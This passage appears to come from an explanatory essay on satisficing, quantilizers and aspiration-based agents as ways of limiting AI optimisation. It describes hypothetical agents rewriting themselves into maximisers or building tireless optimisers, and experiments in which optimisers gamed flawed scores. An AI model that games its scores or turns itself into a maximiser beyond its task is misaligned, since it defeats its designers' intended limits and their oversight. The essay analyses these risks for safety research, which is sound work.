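The standard can also change. Simon suggested that people raise their standard when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when such options are scarce. A cleaning robot with a standard like this might meet it easily, raise it, and keep cleaning well past the point where its owner can see any difference.

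An agent whose standard is fixed but unattainable never settles either. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that chooses repeatedly between options with unknown chances of success. It gives each option the value

value = share of past trials spent on the option × (average result − standard)

Suppose the agent has tried option A 80 times with 60% success and option B 20 times with 70% success. If the standard is 50%, the values are 0.08 for A and 0.04 for B, so the agent stays with A although B's success rate is higher. If the standard is 90%, the values are −0.24 and −0.04, and the agent switches to B. But B's value falls as its share of the trials grows, so the agent later returns to A. If the success rates stay the same, it keeps alternating and ends up choosing A 40% of the time and B 60%. In simulations, Shinriki and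 colleagues found that adjusting the standard to fit the evidence reduced the agent's losses.

### Whether a satisficer becomes a maximiser

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that satisficing offers little protection once an agent can rewrite itself. His example is an agent whose goal is an expected total of nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

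By definition, such an agent accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine. Armstrong then claims that if the agent turned itself into a maximiser, the expected total would be at least as high as if it stayed a satisficer. This is nearly a mathematical truth if both have the same abilities and information, because a maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected total and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong notes an exception when others punish maximisers. His last premise is that rewriting itself may be easier for the agent than working out a complicated plan of its own. He gives no evidence for this, and it depends heavily on the task, since a robot that needs to sweep a floor can surely do that more easily than rewrite itself.

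Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers to be as dangerous as maximisers unless their programming carefully rules out this move.

A reader of the post, BruceyB, gave a case in which a satisficer can meet its standard only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5. A maximiser would refuse and get ten, for an expected total of nine.

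But Sally needs to rewrite herself only because she makes each choice separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy beforehand, she could plan to refuse the first prize. She would also have no reason to rewrite herself if her utility were capped, because she would then value nine and ten equally.

Other readers objected that a plan can be acceptable without being preferred. If the agent already expects to meet its standard, it gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. One commenter accepted this but expected that the agent would often fall short. When several plans meet the standard, the outcome depends on the order in which the agent considers them. A robot that could simply sweep may instead build a tireless optimiser if it thinks of that plan first.

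Armstrong's later post *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) makes a more modest claim. Whenever a maximiser would strictly prefer one plan to another, a satisficer will rate that plan at least as highly. It can therefore always act as a maximiser would, but it doesn't have to. The definition doesn't settle how it will behave, so a designer has to add the desired restraint separately, for example by specifying how the agent breaks ties. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a system that ranks satisfactory options by its goals in order of urgency, or chooses a conservative standby option when it is very uncertain.

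### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of restraint, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her agent, called a quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q, so a q of 0.01 means the top 1%.

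The random choice limits how far the agent can depart from the trusted distribution. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and D(a) is its probability under the trusted distribution, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm that each action does, and adding up over all actions, gives

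expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the trusted distribution / q

as long as no action has negative harm. Suppose that people cleaning a room cause a serious accident one time in a million. A robot with q at 0.01 then causes one at most once in 10,000 times, however badly its score misjudges accidents. It reaches that limit only if every accident comes from a plan in the top 1%. With q at one in a million, the limit is 1 and the guarantee is worthless.

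Best-of-N sampling has the same kind of limit. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance in a single draw. The benefits are similar too. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 draws averages 2.51.

A quantilizer ranks plans and picks one at random from those near the top. It has no standard at which its work is finished, but it doesn't aim for the best plan either. Suppose a cleaning robot ranks the ways people clean a room by how much dust they remove, then picks from the top 1%. If one person in twenty leaves less dust than the owner can see, every plan in that 1% will leave the room looking spotless. The robot has no reason to clean more thoroughly than the most careful people do.

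Quantilization partly answers Armstrong's argument that a satisficer may build a maximiser because that is an acceptable plan. The probability that a quantilizer builds one is at most 1/q times the probability under the trusted distribution, so if people would almost never build one, the quantilizer will almost never do so either.

This approach depends on the trusted distribution. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely to be safe. They also ask where such a distribution would come from. Human behaviour is the usual suggestion, but it offers little guidance on tasks that no person can do. A very accurate prediction of one person's actions may also leave too little variety to choose from. If the designers instead used random sequences of motor commands, they would have no reason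 to think that harmful ones were rare.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee holds. He treats true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive, and people's demonstrations lose no more than k to it on average, then

expected true performance ≥ expected proxy score − k / q

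The table applies this to normally distributed proxy scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with k at 0.01.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The proxy score rises slowly as q shrinks, while the possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q, so moderate selection gives the best guarantee. If the hidden part has an upper limit but no lower one, no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimisation has the better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

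Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned points for moving right, and the optimiser parked it on the right-hand hill. In another, a walking robot earned points for leaning forward, and the optimiser made it fall over. In the third, a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, networks trained on the best human demonstrations did better than the optimiser at the intended goal.

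Quantilization clearly did better than imitating all the demonstrations only with the walking robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the trained networks only approximated an ideal quantilizer and learned from a limited sample of demonstrations.

MIRI reports that Taylor also found problems with repeated decisions. If a robot quantilizes three decisions in a row, each with q at 0.01, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing once over whole plans limits the increase to a factor of 100, but good plans for a long task may be very rare among the plans people would produce.

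### Aiming for a range

Another approach sets an upper limit as well as a lower one. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent will still maximise a utility that rises more and more slowly. They suggest one that falls once the agent has enough:

utility = −|target − total reward|

A utility function that peaks at a target and falls beyond it suits an agent that gathers resources other agents also need, because it gives the agent a reason not to take too much. But if the target is for the quality of work, a robot that accidentally left a room cleaner than the target could raise its utility by putting some dirt back. It might therefore be better to set a target for the effort or resources the robot uses.

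Armstrong considered an agent designed to keep its expected utility within a range. Unlike a satisficer, it cannot simply maximise. But if the range is 0.8 to 0.9 and an extreme plan brings a utility of 1, the agent could follow that plan with 85% probability and otherwise do nothing. It could also avoid evidence that might move its expected utility out of the range, such as by not watching a video that would show whether it had succeeded.

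Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a working algorithm in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user gives the agent a set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. At every step, the algorithm calculates which expected totals each action could still lead to. It then chooses an action, possibly at random, and sets a new aspiration for the next step so that the overall expected total stays within the original set.

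Suppose an agent's aspiration is an expected total of exactly five apples, and it can take an action that leads to seven or one that leads to three. It can meet the aspiration by tossing a fair coin to choose between them, even though it will never end up with five. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest preferring actions that keep variation in outcomes small.

Many policies usually satisfy the same aspiration, and satisficing doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. Designers can therefore add safety criteria to guide the choice. An agent might stay close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations in which a fault could make its surroundings very unpredictable.

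Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets any achievable aspiration, provided that the agent has an exact model of its environment, the number of situations is finite, and it can never return to an earlier one. In experiments with small, randomly generated environments, they measured how much computation part of the algorithm needs and found that it grew roughly in line with the number of quantities in the aspiration. They mention encouraging early results for agents that learn instead of calculating everything from a model. They did not test the safety criteria, so the paper does not show that such an agent behaves more safely while pursuing its aspiration.

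### What weaker optimisation costs

Researchers at Google DeepMind are sceptical of both satisficers and quantilizers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The intuition behind these designs, they explain, is that an agent needs more optimisation to discover a way of cheating than to do what its designers want. But they expect weaker optimisation to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts. They therefore don't expect the gain in safety to justify the loss of performance.

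Their reasoning is sound. If only one in a billion of the plans people would produce is a good plan for curing a disease, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% will almost never find one. But they don't measure the loss, and they acknowledge that most of these methods had not yet been tested in frontier AI systems. The exception they name is training that uses a short time horizon and relies on an overseer's approval.

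The loss also depends on how good the work already is. If the remaining improvements are too small for users to notice and have no later effects, users lose nothing when the agent stops. When the score is badly flawed, weaker optimisation can improve the result, as in Carey's three tasks. The objection is strongest against a restriction that applies equally to every task, including those where users would still see a large improvement.

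A more selective rule could ignore only small gains. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes planning programs that keep revising a plan for improvements of less than 1% and put off carrying it out. One proposed remedy replaces the current plan only if the gain, after allowing for the cost of switching, exceeds a threshold such as 1% to 2% of the task's total cost. The program must also carry out several steps before reconsidering, and can make only a limited number of changes in a given period.

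Such a threshold can still capture small improvements that add up to a large one. Suppose the current plan costs 100 and the threshold is 1, ignoring switching costs. The program rejects a plan that costs 99.5, but because it keeps comparing new plans with the original 100, it will accept one that costs 98.9. A designer could set a similar threshold near the smallest difference that users notice.

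### Whether laziness would last

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such restraint would survive in a very capable AI. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another online supplement to their book, they argue that if a person who hates work could create a hard-working servant, doing so would be the lazy choice. They also argue that lazy people are not necessarily easy to satisfy, and they ask people who claim to have no great ambitions whether they would consider letting a reliable genie wipe out malaria.

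These examples work best against agents like Tucker's Mary, which hold back to save effort. As an agent becomes more capable, it can do more with the same effort, so its laziness rules out fewer actions. An agent like Suzy, which wants no more than enough, has no such reason to accept the genie's offer. For agents that simply do whatever gets the job done, Yudkowsky and Soares say only that building a servant might be about as easy as doing the work. Like Armstrong's argument, this doesn't show that an agent will do something just because it may.

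The shorter supplement *Can we just make it lazy?* calls satisficing AIs unstable because they would not object to removing their own laziness. Even a satisficer with no preference for the change could be unstable, since it might become a maximiser by chance and would then rarely have a reason to change back. If the chance of this were 0.1% at each decision, there would be a 95% chance of it happening within 3,000 decisions. This assumes that the option keeps coming up and that nothing in the agent's design rules it out. A tie-breaking rule that favours inaction, or a trusted distribution in which such a step is extremely rare, would make the change much less likely.

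Yudkowsky and Soares also consider training an AI to be lazy by penalising it for working too hard on practice problems. They predict that this would produce only a "surface patch" that would fail once the AI could cure cancer or change itself. Their main reason is that planning to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning to push it a little and never build anything that pushes harder. They call this a recurring lesson of research on the problem but cite no particular results there, and they describe the lazy servant and their other examples as simplified versions of the claim. The prediction could still be right, but it concerns systems that nobody has built, and the examples don't establish it.

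Yudkowsky and Soares's remaining objection is commercial. They expect that no company would train an AI to hold back, because users will pay for persistent agents. This is plausible for work that users can see getting better. But improvements that users can't see still take computing time. The company may have to pay for that time, which would give it a reason to want an AI that stops.
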